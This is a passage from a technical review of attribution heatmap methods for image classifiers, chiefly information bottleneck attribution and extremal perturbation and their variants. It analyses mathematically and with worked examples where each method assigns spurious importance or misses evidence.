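maximise I[Y, Z] − β I[R, Z].

I[R, Z] is the mutual information, the average amount by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty about Z. The number β sets the price of information. For the first term, Schulz and colleagues substitute the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the class. The second term is harder. By definition,

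I[R, Z] = E[KL(P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z))],

where E is the average over pictures and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are the same. P(Z|R) is easy, because Z is normally distributed once R is fixed. But P(Z) would require integrating over every feature map the network can produce. Schulz and colleagues replace it with a simple distribution Q(Z), in which all units are independent and each is normal with its own μ and σ². Multiplying and dividing by Q inside the logarithm splits the expression into two parts:

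I[R, Z] = E[KL(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z))] − KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)).

The part after the minus sign cannot be negative, so the first part is at least as large as the true information. IBA uses the first part as its information loss, L_I, and minimises

L = cross-entropy + β L_I.

A poor Q can thus make the estimate too high but never too low. Overestimates are the worse error when the concern is spurious importance, because they can assign information to a place that doesn't carry it. For example, if two channels always have the same value, L_I counts both in full although the second largely repeats the first. The bound also holds only for the average over pictures. A heatmap shows the KL term for one picture, so its values in bits are not strictly an upper bound on any quantity for that picture.

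### What it costs to keep one unit

Both distributions in L_I are normal, which gives the cost of a unit in closed form. Let r = (R − μ)/σ be the number of standard deviations by which the activation differs from its mean. The cost is then

−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²r²] − ½ nats,

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For r = 2 and λ = 0.5, this is 0.693 + ½(0.25 + 1) − 0.5, or about 0.82 nats.

| λ | Cost at r = 0 | Cost at r = 2 |
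|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.46 bits | 1.18 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.61 bits | 4.94 bits |
| 0.993 | 6.50 bits | 9.35 bits |

This formula does not include the class, which affects the heatmap only through the λ that the optimisation finds. At equal λ, an unusual activation adds more to the heatmap than an ordinary one. If a striking background object and a patch of sky are both only partly removed, the object will therefore be brighter, even if neither had any influence.

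Schulz and colleagues score each position by summing the information, in bits, across its channels. In VGG-16 they use a layer with 512 channels on a 28 × 28 grid, so small amounts can add up. If every channel keeps 0.01 bits, the position scores 5.1 bits, or 0.08 bits per pixel when spread over the 64 pixels of the cell. That is still small compared with the values in the paper's opening example, a photograph of monkeys whose faces get up to 3 bits per pixel while the tree gets close to zero.

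Unlike Grad-CAM heatmaps, IBA heatmaps of different images are comparable in principle, because bits are an absolute unit. This holds only if the software doesn't rescale the heatmaps for display.

### Ten steps for each picture

Schulz and colleagues' main version, the Per-Sample Bottleneck, fits a new set of λ values to every picture.

1. Write λ as the sigmoid of an unrestricted number α, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and start with α = 5 for every unit. Then λ is about 0.993 and the network works almost as usual.
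2. Make ten copies of the picture, add different noise to each, and compute the loss L.
3. Change every α in the direction that lowers L, using Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, with a learning rate of 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten updates.
5. Compute the cost of each unit, add up the channels and stretch the grid to the size of the picture.

The method also smooths the λ values over neighbouring positions during optimisation, using a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of one cell. Without smoothing, the heatmap breaks up into a grid pattern because pooling and convolutions that move in steps of two skip some positions.

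The penalty weight β has to suit the number of units, k, which is 401,408 for the VGG-16 layer. Schulz and colleagues recommend β = 10/k. At 1000/k or more, the optimisation removes all the information and the heatmap is uniform. They also measured ResNet-50's accuracy with the fitted noise in place. It was 98% at β = 10/k and 43% at 100/k, compared with 76% without the noise.

Accuracy can exceed the original because the optimisation uses the correct label and replaces evidence for other classes with noise. In the toy model f = A − B, it would remove B. A dark area in an IBA heatmap may therefore have counted against the class, as in Grad-CAM after its ReLU. Because the cross-entropy depends on the class probability, a region can also be assigned bits for lowering another class's logit without changing the target class's logit.

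The choice of layer is a compromise. Late layers have coarse grids, so their heatmaps are blurred. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) describes the same loss of detail in two other networks and chooses fairly early layers by comparing the heatmaps by eye. But in early layers the activations fit the normal distribution Q less well, which can make the heatmap spread beyond the object. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) moved the bottleneck of a VGG-16 towards the input, and the heatmap for a picture of a broom spread to a trashcan and the area around it, until the broom hardly stood out. Schulz and colleagues chose the layer and most other settings by searching for the best score on a pixel-removal test, which was also one of the tests they used to compare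 IBA with other methods.

### Can ten updates clear an irrelevant unit?

Ten updates are few for an optimisation with 401,408 unknowns, but when a unit has no effect on the output, only the penalty changes α, and it always pushes α down. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so while the gradient stays steady, α falls by about 1 per update, however small β is. Near λ = 0, the penalty's gradient shrinks, and so do the steps. Here is the calculation for a unit with r = 2, Adam's usual settings and no smoothing.

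| Updates | α | λ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.993 | 9.35 bits |
| 5 | about 0 | 0.50 | 1.16 bits |
| 10 | −4.2 | 0.015 | 0.001 bits |

Together, 512 such channels add up to only about half a bit for the cell. Ten updates are enough, but five would have left clearly visible importance over every irrelevant region.

Smoothing partly undoes this. If the optimisation keeps everything on one side of a straight edge and nothing on the other, smoothing leaves λ at about 0.7 in the first row of cells on the kept side and about 0.3 in the first row on the null side. With r = 2, these values correspond to 2.49 and 0.41 bits per channel, so the null row is about a sixth as bright as the row next to it. Stretching the grid to the image's size then extends the colour by another half cell, which is 4 pixels here, compared with 16 for a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM grid.

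Receptive fields add a larger error. A unit in this layer of VGG-16 depends on a 60 × 60 pixel window, but its cell covers only 8 × 8 pixels. As with Grad-CAM, a cell over an empty patch can therefore be bright because of something nearby, which here can be up to 26 pixels outside the cell.

The noise can also keep α from falling steadily over an irrelevant region. At β = 10/k, the penalty on a unit has a gradient of only about 0.000025. Units in such a region often have a slight effect on the output, and ten noisy copies give a rough estimate of it, whose sign may change from one update to the next. When this estimate outweighs the penalty, α can rise as well as fall. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that heatmaps vary slightly between runs for this reason.

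Finally, the optimisation may keep a region because replacing it with noise would make the classification worse. For example, a plain lawn may have no effect on the dog score, while random features in its place raise the score for "jigsaw puzzle". Keeping the lawn then lowers the cross-entropy, so the method assigns it bits. The lawn is therefore not null when the reference input is noise, although it might be when the reference is blur.

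### A trained network that predicts the mask

The second version, the Readout Bottleneck, needs no optimisation for each picture. Schulz and colleagues train a small extra network on the ImageNet training set to predict the λ values from feature maps at several depths of the classifier. This network has three convolutional layers with 1 × 1 filters. Training takes 20 epochs (passes through the data) according to the main text, but 10 according to the table of settings. After training, each heatmap needs a single forward pass.

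The disadvantage of the Readout version is that its predicted mask is not checked against the picture being explained. The small network learns which regions usually matter in similar pictures, so it can mark a region that is irrelevant in this one. ResNet-50 also classified fewer pictures correctly with Readout masks than with Per-Sample masks (66% compared with 98% at β = 10/k). Part of that gap is expected, because the Readout network does not receive the correct label when it makes a heatmap. Schulz and colleagues recommend the Per-Sample version, and most later work builds on it.

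### What zero bits guarantee

Schulz and colleagues emphasise that their method, unlike earlier ones, guarantees that regions with zero bits are not necessary for the prediction. A unit is assigned zero bits only if λ = 0, so a region with zero bits passes on nothing but noise. If the network still predicts the class, it can do so with all the zero-bit regions replaced by noise at once, which removing one patch at a time could not establish.

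The condition about the prediction often fails at β = 100/k, where ResNet-50 lost the correct class for more than half of the pictures. For those pictures, a dark region proves nothing. The sigmoid also never reaches exactly zero, so in practice the guarantee has to cover scores "close to zero", as the paper's abstract puts it. Finally, the guarantee applies to units in a hidden layer, so the pixels under a dark cell may still have influenced a bright cell nearby.

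"Not necessary" is also a weaker claim than "null". Schulz and colleagues add that the network may still use information from a zero-bit region when no noise is present. In the toy model f = max(A, B), either patch is enough, so the solution with the lowest loss keeps one and replaces the other with noise. If it keeps A, B gets zero bits, and the guarantee holds because B is unnecessary. But B is redundant rather than null, and in another run the noise might have led the method to keep B instead. Schulz and colleagues expect that the method may discard some of the evidence in pictures with several objects of the same class.

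IBA sometimes keeps several sources of evidence instead of picking one. The information penalty rises faster and faster with λ, so for r = 2, two units at λ = 0.25 add 0.56 bits together, while one unit at λ = 0.5 adds 1.18 bits. If the network adds up its evidence instead of taking the maximum, sharing the signal between two places gives a lower penalty, and IBA marks both as important.

Ruling out spurious importance requires the converse of the guarantee, that a null region always gets zero bits. This would hold for units at the exact minimum of L without smoothing, because replacing a null unit with noise leaves the cross-entropy unchanged and removes its entire information penalty, so λ = 0 is the best value. But IBA stops after ten updates, smooths the mask, stretches a coarse grid to image size and infers positions from units with wide input windows. Each of these can put bits on a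 null region, and no theorem limits how many. The guarantee therefore applies only to the dark parts of the heatmap, and a bright region may still be irrelevant.

### InputIBA: moving the bottleneck to the pixels

Zhang and colleagues designed InputIBA to produce a heatmap at the image's resolution without upscaling or summing over channels. Applying IBA's bottleneck directly to the pixels would fail because the normal approximation is least accurate there, so InputIBA works in three stages. First, it runs ordinary IBA on a hidden layer. Next, it searches for a pixel mask, λ_G, that makes the image produce about the same hidden features as the IBA bottleneck. This search uses adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the two sets of features. Finally, it optimises another pixel mask, Λ, on the usual objective, with λ_G built into the reference distribution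 Q.

The middle stage's mask, λ_G, determines the new penalty for keeping each pixel. The penalty is the same as in IBA where λ_G = 0, and zero for any Λ where λ_G = 1. In the last stage, it therefore favors removing pixels that λ_G rejected, while pixels that λ_G accepted are removed only if the classification favors it. If the hidden-layer IBA passed something irrelevant and the search traced it back to its pixels, InputIBA can keep those pixels without penalty.

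In the broom picture, InputIBA marked the broom and left out the trashcan. This is only suggestive, because Zhang and colleagues judged the trashcan irrelevant by looking at the picture, and the network may have used it. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, InputIBA scored 0.476, IBA 0.356 and Grad-CAM 0.283 on a measure of how well the heat stays inside boxes drawn by people. InputIBA also did best when the researchers inserted or deleted pixels in order of importance. When they retrained a network on pictures with the most important pixels removed, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation did slightly better than InputIBA, but smoothing InputIBA's heatmaps eliminated the difference.

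InputIBA's clearest gain was on text. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) had already applied IBA to language models and reported better results than two widely used methods on four datasets. Zhang and colleagues used a recurrent network, which reads a review word by word and carries information from one position to the next. IBA on a hidden layer marked nearly every word as important, while InputIBA marked only a few relevant ones. However, InputIBA is more complex and slower, taking 24 seconds to produce a heatmap for one picture.

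### Bottlenecks for models of images and text

Vision-language models such as CLIP have no fixed list of classes. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and compares them by their cosine similarity, which is high when the lists point in the same direction. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) adapts IBA by replacing the cross-entropy with this similarity. The resulting method, M2IB, adds noise to the picture's features until only the information that makes it similar to the caption remains. It needs no labels and can do the same to the caption.

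M2IB uses noise with mean zero and a single user-chosen variance for the whole layer, rather than matching the noise to each unit. Q has variance 1, so if the noise has a different variance, M2IB assigns information even to a unit that contains only noise. With a noise variance of 0.1, for example, it assigns such a unit 0.70 nats. With a variance of 1, which gave the best results for images, it assigns zero, as IBA does.

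Wang and colleagues compared M2IB with five other methods on web pictures with captions and on chest X-rays with radiologists' descriptions. With M2IB, showing CLIP only the highlighted part of a web picture improved the match with the caption for 42% of the pictures, compared with 37% for the best competitor and 18% for Grad-CAM. On the X-rays, M2IB's highlighted area overlapped with the radiologists' boxes by 22.6%, barely more than the runner-up's 21.7%. Wang and colleagues concede that M2IB sometimes marks only a fraction of the relevant object and that the heatmap changes with the layer, the noise variance and β. A smaller β enlarges the highlighted area, so the user partly controls its size.

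In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) object to this dependence on β and to the randomness of the noise. They also note that a KL divergence cannot be negative, so a score in bits cannot show evidence against a caption. In their example, M2IB still highlights a cat's face when the caption is about a dog.

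Their alternative, NIB, adds no noise. It multiplies all the features of a layer by a single number that rises from 0 to 1, and adds up how much each feature contributes to the change in similarity along the way. The scores can be negative, and they sum to the total change. A feature whose value never affects the similarity has a gradient of zero throughout, so its score is exactly zero. NIB thus provides the converse guarantee that IBA lacks, though again only for features in a hidden layer, not for pixels. The tradeoff is that NIB, unlike IBA, does not measure importance in bits. When CLIP was given only the highlighted part, similarity fell less with NIB than with M2IB on two datasets (0.94 against 1.12, and 0.90 against 1.16) and by practically the same amount on a third.

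Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, argue that bottleneck methods produce "forced explanations" when a caption doesn't fit the image, because the objective requires a good match from every image-caption pair. Their method estimates how reliable each pair is and relaxes this requirement for unreliable ones. It leaves the heatmap nearly blank for mismatched pairs.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is useful for finding the objects a caption describes, but it doesn't test whether the marked regions influenced the score. If the caption is "a dog" and the picture shows a kitchen, CLIP still computes a similarity, and some regions raise or lower it. Blanking the heatmap could hide the patterns that lead CLIP to score a wrong caption highly.

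### Noise on pixels with a diffusion model

*Diffusion Models for Attribution* (Chen, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2025) also adds noise to the pixels but avoids the normal approximation. It draws on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. One network assigns each pixel value its own signal-to-noise ratio, and training lowers the average logarithm of these ratios while requiring the classifier to still predict the class. A second network learns to remove the noise. The information in a pixel is half of this network's error, summed over noise levels from no signal to the chosen ratio, so a pixel that the network can guess from the rest of the picture carries little information.

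This penalty puts the same pressure on a pixel however noisy the pixel already is, whereas the pressure IBA's penalty puts on a unit fades as λ approaches zero. In principle, this penalty should therefore clear irrelevant pixels more thoroughly.

Chen and colleagues' main test starts from pure noise and restores pixel values in order of importance until VGG-16 is 90% confident. Over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, their method needed 2.5% of the values on average, InputIBA 13.2% and IBA 16.5%. This shows that their method ranks a small sufficient set first. The network may not have relied on that set in the intact photograph, though, because a few bright specks in a field of noise are unlike anything in the training data, and the optimisation could have found specks that happen to trigger the class. The ranking below the first 2.5% doesn't affect the result, so a null region could have a moderate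 score without changing it.

### Several layers at once in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, IBA's bottleneck can be placed on the patch tokens after any block. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, show that the heatmap depends heavily on the choice of block. For one picture, the heatmap from an early block marked a barrel, and those from later blocks marked the top and the bottom of the wheels. Heatmaps from blocks that were further apart resembled each other less, and no block was best for most pictures.

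Hong and colleagues' method, CoIBA, puts bottlenecks into many blocks and gives each patch one λ, shared across those blocks and all channels. According to the paper's supplement, the bottlenecks span layers 4 to 12 in the smaller of the two model sizes. The rest of the procedure closely follows IBA, with ten Adam updates at a learning rate of 1. They report more faithful heatmaps than earlier methods on pixel insertion and deletion, among other tests. They also claim a stronger guarantee, that what CoIBA discards is unnecessary in every chosen layer.

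Like IBA's guarantee, this one applies to the patches CoIBA leaves out, not to those it marks as important. Sharing λ across layers keeps more patches, since a patch has to stay if any of the layers needs it. This helps recover missing evidence but doesn't reduce spurious importance. It also doesn't undo the mixing between patches, which self-attention has already begun before layer 4.

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) addresses the cause of this problem by training a network with a limit on how much information attention can move between patches. With less mixing, a token's position is a better guide to where its information came from. But the result is a new network with its own way of classifying images, so, like the rebuilt networks that class activation mapping required, it can't explain a classifier that is already in use.

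## Extremal perturbation: searching for the most telling region of a given size

Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) adds noise to hidden features, so readers of its heatmap still have to infer which pixels fed those features. Extremal perturbation changes the image itself. It blurs everything outside a region, measures the class score, and searches for the region of a chosen size that gives the highest score. The heatmap is that region, with values close to 1 inside and close to 0 outside. Wide receptive fields therefore cause less trouble than they do for Grad-CAM and IBA. The main risk of spurious importance comes from the chosen size, because the region has to be that large even if the evidence covers a smaller area.

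### Meaningful perturbation and its penalty weights

The method grew out of an earlier one, meaningful perturbation, which Fong and Vedaldi (2017) introduced in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. A mask m gives every pixel u a value m(u) between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 blurs it fully. Write m ⊗ x for the picture x after masking and Φ for the class score. In one version, the search looks for the mask that maximises

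Φ(m ⊗ x) − λ Σᵤ m(u) − β S(m).

The second term charges a price λ for every pixel kept, and the third charges a price β for roughness, S(m).

The result depends heavily on these penalty weights. Suppose the best mask covering 5% of a picture scores 6, the best one covering 10% scores 9, and the best one covering 20% scores 10. The table shows each score minus its area penalty, ignoring roughness.

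| Price per 1% of the picture | 5% mask | 10% mask | 20% mask | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.75 | 8.5 | 9 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | −6 | 5% |

The picture and the network are the same in each row, but the highlighted area varies by a factor of four. The result also depends on the scale of the scores. If a second network gave every mask twice the score, an area weight of 0.8 would select the 10% mask instead of the 5% mask. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object that a class score, an area and a measure of roughness have no common unit, so a particular balance between them has no clear meaning. The 2017 paper uses an area weight of 10⁻⁴ for most of its heatmaps and 10⁻³ for its object localization tests. Fong and Vedaldi also noticed that very small objects did not stand out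 in their heatmaps, and blamed the two penalties.

### A fixed area instead of a price

The 2019 method removes the price of area by fixing the area. For a chosen fraction a of the picture, it looks for

mₐ = the mask of area a, among sufficiently smooth masks, that maximises Φ(m ⊗ x).

In the example, the masks of 5%, 10% and 20% are now three separate answers to three separate questions. To choose among them, one sets a target score Φ₀ and takes the smallest area that reaches it:

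a* = min{a : Φ(mₐ ⊗ x) ≥ Φ₀}.

Fong and colleagues call the mask of area a* extremal because no smaller mask reaches the target Φ₀. With a target of 9, the 10% mask is extremal. In their experiments, Φ₀ is the logit of the original image.

Taken literally, this definition rules out spurious importance. Suppose the reference input is a blurred image and an extremal mask contains a null region. Blurring that region too would shrink the mask without changing the score, so a smaller mask would also reach Φ₀, which contradicts the definition. But the argument assumes masks of any shape and area, and a search that always finds the best one, and the actual algorithm satisfies none of these assumptions.

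### Blur as the way to remove pixels

The mask m sets the strength of a Gaussian blur at each pixel u. The blur's standard deviation is σ_max · (1 − m(u)), so a pixel with m(u) = 1 stays sharp. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, which implements the method, sets σ_max to 20 pixels by default and can fade pixels to black instead of blurring them.

Blur avoids the hard edges of a grey square, but it removes fine detail while leaving broad areas of colour. At a standard deviation of 20 pixels, a striped pattern that repeats every 50 pixels keeps about 4% of its contrast, while one that repeats every 224 pixels, the full width of the picture, keeps about 85%. If a network uses a wide green lawn as evidence for "ox", blurring the lawn leaves most of that evidence in place, so the search may omit the lawn from the region it selects. This error excludes a relevant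 region rather than adding an irrelevant one, so a dark area may still have supplied colour that the network used.

### The area term

The search uses gradients, so it has to allow mask values between 0 and 1. A separate term pushes them towards a region of the right size with a sharp edge. It sorts the mask values from smallest to largest and compares them with a row rₐ that contains zeros for the first 1 − a of the positions and ones for the rest:

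Rₐ(m) = ‖vecsort(m) − rₐ‖².

Suppose a picture has four pixels with mask values 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and a = 0.5. Sorting the values gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, and the target row is 0, 0, 1, 1. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.01, so R = 0.22. A mask of 0.5 everywhere would incur no penalty from a term based only on the average, because its average is exactly a. Here its penalty is 4 × 0.25 = 1, more than four times that of the first mask.

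The search then maximises Φ(m ⊗ x) − λRₐ(m). This again includes a weight λ, but Fong and colleagues make it as large as the arithmetic allows, so that the area is nearly exact and λ has little effect on which mask the search selects. λ starts at 300 and doubles after one third and two thirds of the 1,600 steps, ending at 1,200. The mask starts with the whole image visible. They run the search separately for areas of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, normally on VGG-16 with the logit as the score.

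Facebook's code differs from this description in several ways. By default it runs for 800 steps and multiplies the weight by 1.0035 at each step, so the weight grows from 300 to about 4,900. It averages the squared differences instead of summing them, and it mirrors the masked picture at every other step. It also measures the area on a canvas that extends beyond the picture. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the canvas is 260 × 260, so a mask with a nominal area of 10% that lies entirely inside the picture covers about 13% of it.

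### Smooth masks

Without a limit on roughness, the search finds masks that exploit the network's quirks. Fong and Vedaldi showed two examples of masks meant to delete the evidence for a class. One added swirls along the rim of a cup. The other left a pole intact and added sharp artefacts to the sky, so its heatmap marks empty sky. Both masks lowered the score by creating patterns that do not occur in photographs, so they are poor evidence of what the network used in the original picture.

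Their remedies were to shift the mask by a few pixels at random, to penalise roughness and to enlarge the mask from a 28 × 28 grid. The 2019 method builds the smoothness into the mask, which removes the price β. It optimises a small auxiliary mask m̄ and computes the full mask from it by max-convolution:

m(u) = maxᵥ k(u − v) m̄(v),

where k is a bump that equals 1 at its centre and falls off with distance. For example, take one row of values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and a bump of 0.5, 1, 0.5. Ordinary smoothing, which divides by the bump's total of 2, gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, and no pixel remains fully visible. Max-convolution gives 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. The peak survives, and Fong and colleagues prove that the mask can never change more steeply than the bump does. In practice they replace the maximum with a soft version, because a true maximum passes a gradient to only one point at a time.

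For a 224 × 224 picture, the code's auxiliary mask uses 32 × 32 values, or 1,024 numbers, to control 50,176 pixels. This makes it hard to draw swirls. But one active grid point keeps a disc about 21 pixels wide fully visible, and the mask does not fall to half strength until about 23 pixels from the centre, so the smallest complete region covers about 3% of the picture. If the network relied on a shirt button 10 pixels across, the mask would also include a good deal of the shirt around it.

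### Preservation, deletion and the hybrid

The search described so far keeps a region and looks for a high score, which Fong and colleagues call preservation. Deletion blurs the region and looks for a low score from the rest of the image. The hybrid maximises the difference between the two scores, Φ(m ⊗ x) − Φ((1 − m) ⊗ x).

The choice matters most when evidence is redundant. Suppose an image has three patches of equal size, A, B and C, and the score is max(A, B), so either A or B is enough and C has no effect. The chosen area has room for two patches.

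| Region | Score with only the region visible | Score with the region blurred | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Preservation rates all three pairs equally, and two of them include the null patch, C. Deletion and the hybrid both select A and B. With room for only one patch, preservation avoids C, but deletion rates C as highly as A or B because blurring any single patch leaves the score at 1. The hybrid still avoids C, since keeping it scores 0 − 1 = −1 and keeping A or B scores 0. The hybrid is the safest of the three in this example, but most of the 2019 results, including the comparison with other methods, use preservation.

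### Does more area mean a higher score?

Fong and colleagues expected that revealing more of an image to the network would not lower the best mask's score. They compared masks at all pairs of areas below a* and found that the larger mask scored at least as high in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. They conclude that networks mostly add up evidence monotonically.

The figure is less impressive than it looks. With the standard list of areas, an image whose extremal area is 0.05 or 0.1 has at most one smaller area on the list, so there is no pair to compare and the image passes automatically. One would also expect this result if much of the additional area had no effect.

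Above a*, increasing the area often lowers the score. In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping the best 15% or so of the picture gave a higher score than keeping all of it. This can happen, as in the toy model f = A − B, because a full picture contains evidence against the class that the mask can leave out. Some of the excess may also come from the search, which selects the highest score from a vast number of possible masks and can favor masks whose blurring happens to raise the score.

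The surplus affects the choice of a*. Suppose three patches add 7, 4 and −4 to the logit, so the full picture scores 7. The third patch cancels the second, so the first alone reaches this target. The extremal mask therefore leaves out the second patch, although the network used it.

### A fixed area has to be filled

Suppose a picture is divided into 100 equal cells, and the evidence for a class occupies five of them, while the other 95 are null. At a = 0.2, the mask must contain 20 cells, so it includes the five with evidence and 15 cells of filler. Every choice of filler gives the same score, and without the smoothness requirement there would be about 10¹⁷ choices. The heatmap shows the filler as brightly as the evidence, so three quarters of the marked area is spurious.

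The search cannot leave the space empty. In Facebook's version of the area term, leaving one cell in 100 dark when it should be bright adds about 0.01 to the average error. Multiplied by the final weight of 4,900, this becomes a penalty of about 49 points, far more than brightening that cell is likely to lower a logit.

In a real network, the filler's location is not quite random. Almost every pixel shifts the logit a little, so the search tends to select cells that raise it slightly and avoid those that lower it. Smoothness favours cells next to the evidence, since enlarging one blob satisfies the area term just as well as starting another. The sorting in the area term also reinforces small chance differences, pushing a cell just inside the cut-off towards 1 and one just outside towards 0. The filler often ends up as a margin around the evidence. The heatmap can then look like a sensible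 outline of the object, and a viewer has no way to tell the margin from the evidence.

Choosing the smallest sufficient area removes the filler in the ideal case. For example, if the evidence covers five cells, the mask at a = 0.05 reaches the full score. But the standard list has only six areas, and most amounts of evidence fall between them, so some filler usually remains.

| Cells of evidence | Smallest listed area that holds them | Filler cells |
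|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 11 | 20 | 9 |
| 21 | 40 | 19 |

A finer list of areas would help but would require one search per area. It would not solve the problem of weak effects. Suppose five cells supply 19 points of a logit of 20, and the other 95 cells share the remaining point equally. Even the mask covering 80% of the picture reaches only about 19.8, so no area on the list is large enough. If the target were 95% of the original score, five cells would be enough. The definition allows this target, but choosing it reintroduces a free parameter that strongly affects the size of the region.

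Many users never apply the rule. The main function in Facebook's code computes a mask for each area the user requests, by default a single area of 10%, and leaves the user to choose a*.

Fong and colleagues sometimes add up masks of several areas. The pointing game tests whether a map's brightest point lies on the object, and a single mask of zeros and ones has no brightest point. For one set of photographs, they therefore summed the masks for areas of 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and smoothed the total. In the example with five cells of evidence, the smallest mask holds half of the evidence and the other three hold all of it, so an evidence cell totals 3.5 on average. The third mask also holds five cells of filler, and the fourth holds 15. A typical null cell totals about 0.2 if the filler falls in different places in those two masks, but the null cells nearest the evidence reach 2 if both masks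 put it there.

Summing therefore helps by ranking the evidence above the filler, but 20 of the summed heatmap's 37.5 units of brightness still lie on null cells. Smoothing then spreads the colour further, with a standard deviation of 9% of the picture's shorter side, or about 20 pixels in a 224-pixel picture.

### One of two redundant regions

When two regions carry the same evidence and either is enough for the prediction, preserving the second doesn't raise the score. If the area has room for only one, the search keeps whichever it reaches first. If the area is larger, the search can fill the remaining space equally well with the second region or with filler, so the heatmap may mark a null patch and leave out a redundant one, as in the second row of the three-patch table. Zhang and colleagues saw a likely case in a photograph of a dog, where extremal perturbation marked the snout, while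 Grad-CAM and both versions of IBA also marked the ears. They describe the snout as sufficient for the prediction.

Whether the mask omits a second object depends on how the network combines its evidence. If the second object raises the logit further, the preservation mask includes it once the allowed area is large enough. Fong and colleagues show pictures of impalas and spiders in which the mask covers more animals as it grows. In such cases, if the region must reach the full image's logit, the smallest sufficient region has to include the other animals too, unless leaving out evidence against the class raises the logit enough to make up for their absence.

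### Newer ways to set the size

Several recent methods find the region's size during the search. This avoids padding the region to a fixed size but brings back a penalty on area. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, SEAMS. Its mask has an adjustable budget α, which is the mask's average value before clipping to the range from 0 to 1. Giving one region more of the budget leaves less for the others, which drives most values towards 0 or 1 without any sorting. The search minimises the squared difference between the network's outputs for the masked and original pictures, plus 2α.

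The penalty weight of 2 on area is the same for every network and every output, whether a class probability or a long list of internal features. A fixed weight is convenient, but its effect depends on the output. The squared error for a single probability cannot exceed 1, so an area budget above one half adds a penalty larger than any reduction in error could offset. An error summed over many internal features can exceed 1, so a larger budget may still reduce the error by more than the penalty it adds.

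SEAMS also fills the removed area differently. It mixes a heavily blurred copy of the picture with a distractor, which is a copy that the software has warped, recoloured and partly cut out. Using new distractors at every step makes it harder to match the target with colour or texture that survives the blur. The target is the network's original output, so a score above the original counts as an error. Suppose a network computes 3A − B, where A and B each equal 1 when a particular patch is present. With both patches present, the score is 2. Extremal perturbation would keep only A and score 3, whereas keeping B helps SEAMS match the original score, so its bright regions can include evidence against the class.

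Trędowicz and colleagues tested how much of a prediction survives when the network sees only the 10% of pixels that a heatmap ranks highest, with the rest filled in from their surroundings. For a vision transformer, the average probability of the class was 74.2% with SEAMS and 23.7% with extremal perturbation. SEAMS has an advantage here because it optimises exactly what the test measures. The test also needs a ranking of pixels, which a single mask of zeros and ones does not provide. A much shorter SEAMS search of 50 steps scored higher, at 79.6%, possibly because a longer search adapts the mask to SEAMS's own way of filling the picture. The researchers caution that a mask is sufficient only together with that filling.

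They also repeated the search from different random starting points. For the class probability of a small vision transformer, two masks shared on average 62% of the area they covered together. If the masks are the same size, about a quarter of each lies outside the other. The agreement scores don't show whether those parts are filler or redundant evidence of which each run kept a different share. Masks for that transformer and a convolutional network shared only 13% of their combined area, which suggests that the masks depend on the network and not just on the picture.

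*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) replaces the grid of mask values with a closed curve around a movable centre. The curve is described by only a few numbers, which leaves little freedom to exploit quirks of the network. The weight of the area penalty is low while the visible region fails to reproduce the network's internal features, and rises to at most 5 as the match improves. A variant aims at a fixed area, like the 2019 method.

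The curve always encloses a single connected region, which makes the result easy to read but can also add irrelevant area. If the evidence is at both ends of a bus, a single curve must either include the middle or leave out one end. Using several curves helps, but Karimzadeh and colleagues report that the method still handles elongated objects poorly, and they show a picture in which four curves miss the objects. The method as described is also not class-sensitive. Its objective compares internal features without reference to a class, so in a picture of a cat and a dog it gives the same answer for both classes.

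*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (August 2026) trains a mask-making network together with the classifier. The training uses an equally weighted sum of five losses, including ones for sparsity, smoothness and a match between the features of the masked and unmasked pictures. The losses have different scales, so equal weights still leave it unclear what the balance between them means. Joint training also changes the classifier, so the masks cannot explain an already trained network.

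### Minimal regions and sets of regions

Another line of work deals with filler by checking that every part of the region is needed. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) divides a picture into superpixels, small groups of neighbouring, similar pixels. It looks for sets of superpixels that keep at least 90% of the original score when the rest of the picture is blurred, and that contain no smaller set that does the same. A null superpixel cannot belong to such a set, because dropping it would leave the score unchanged and the smaller set would still qualify. The same argument applied to the exact extremal mask, but here the check is feasible because it takes only one run of the network for each superpixel in the set.

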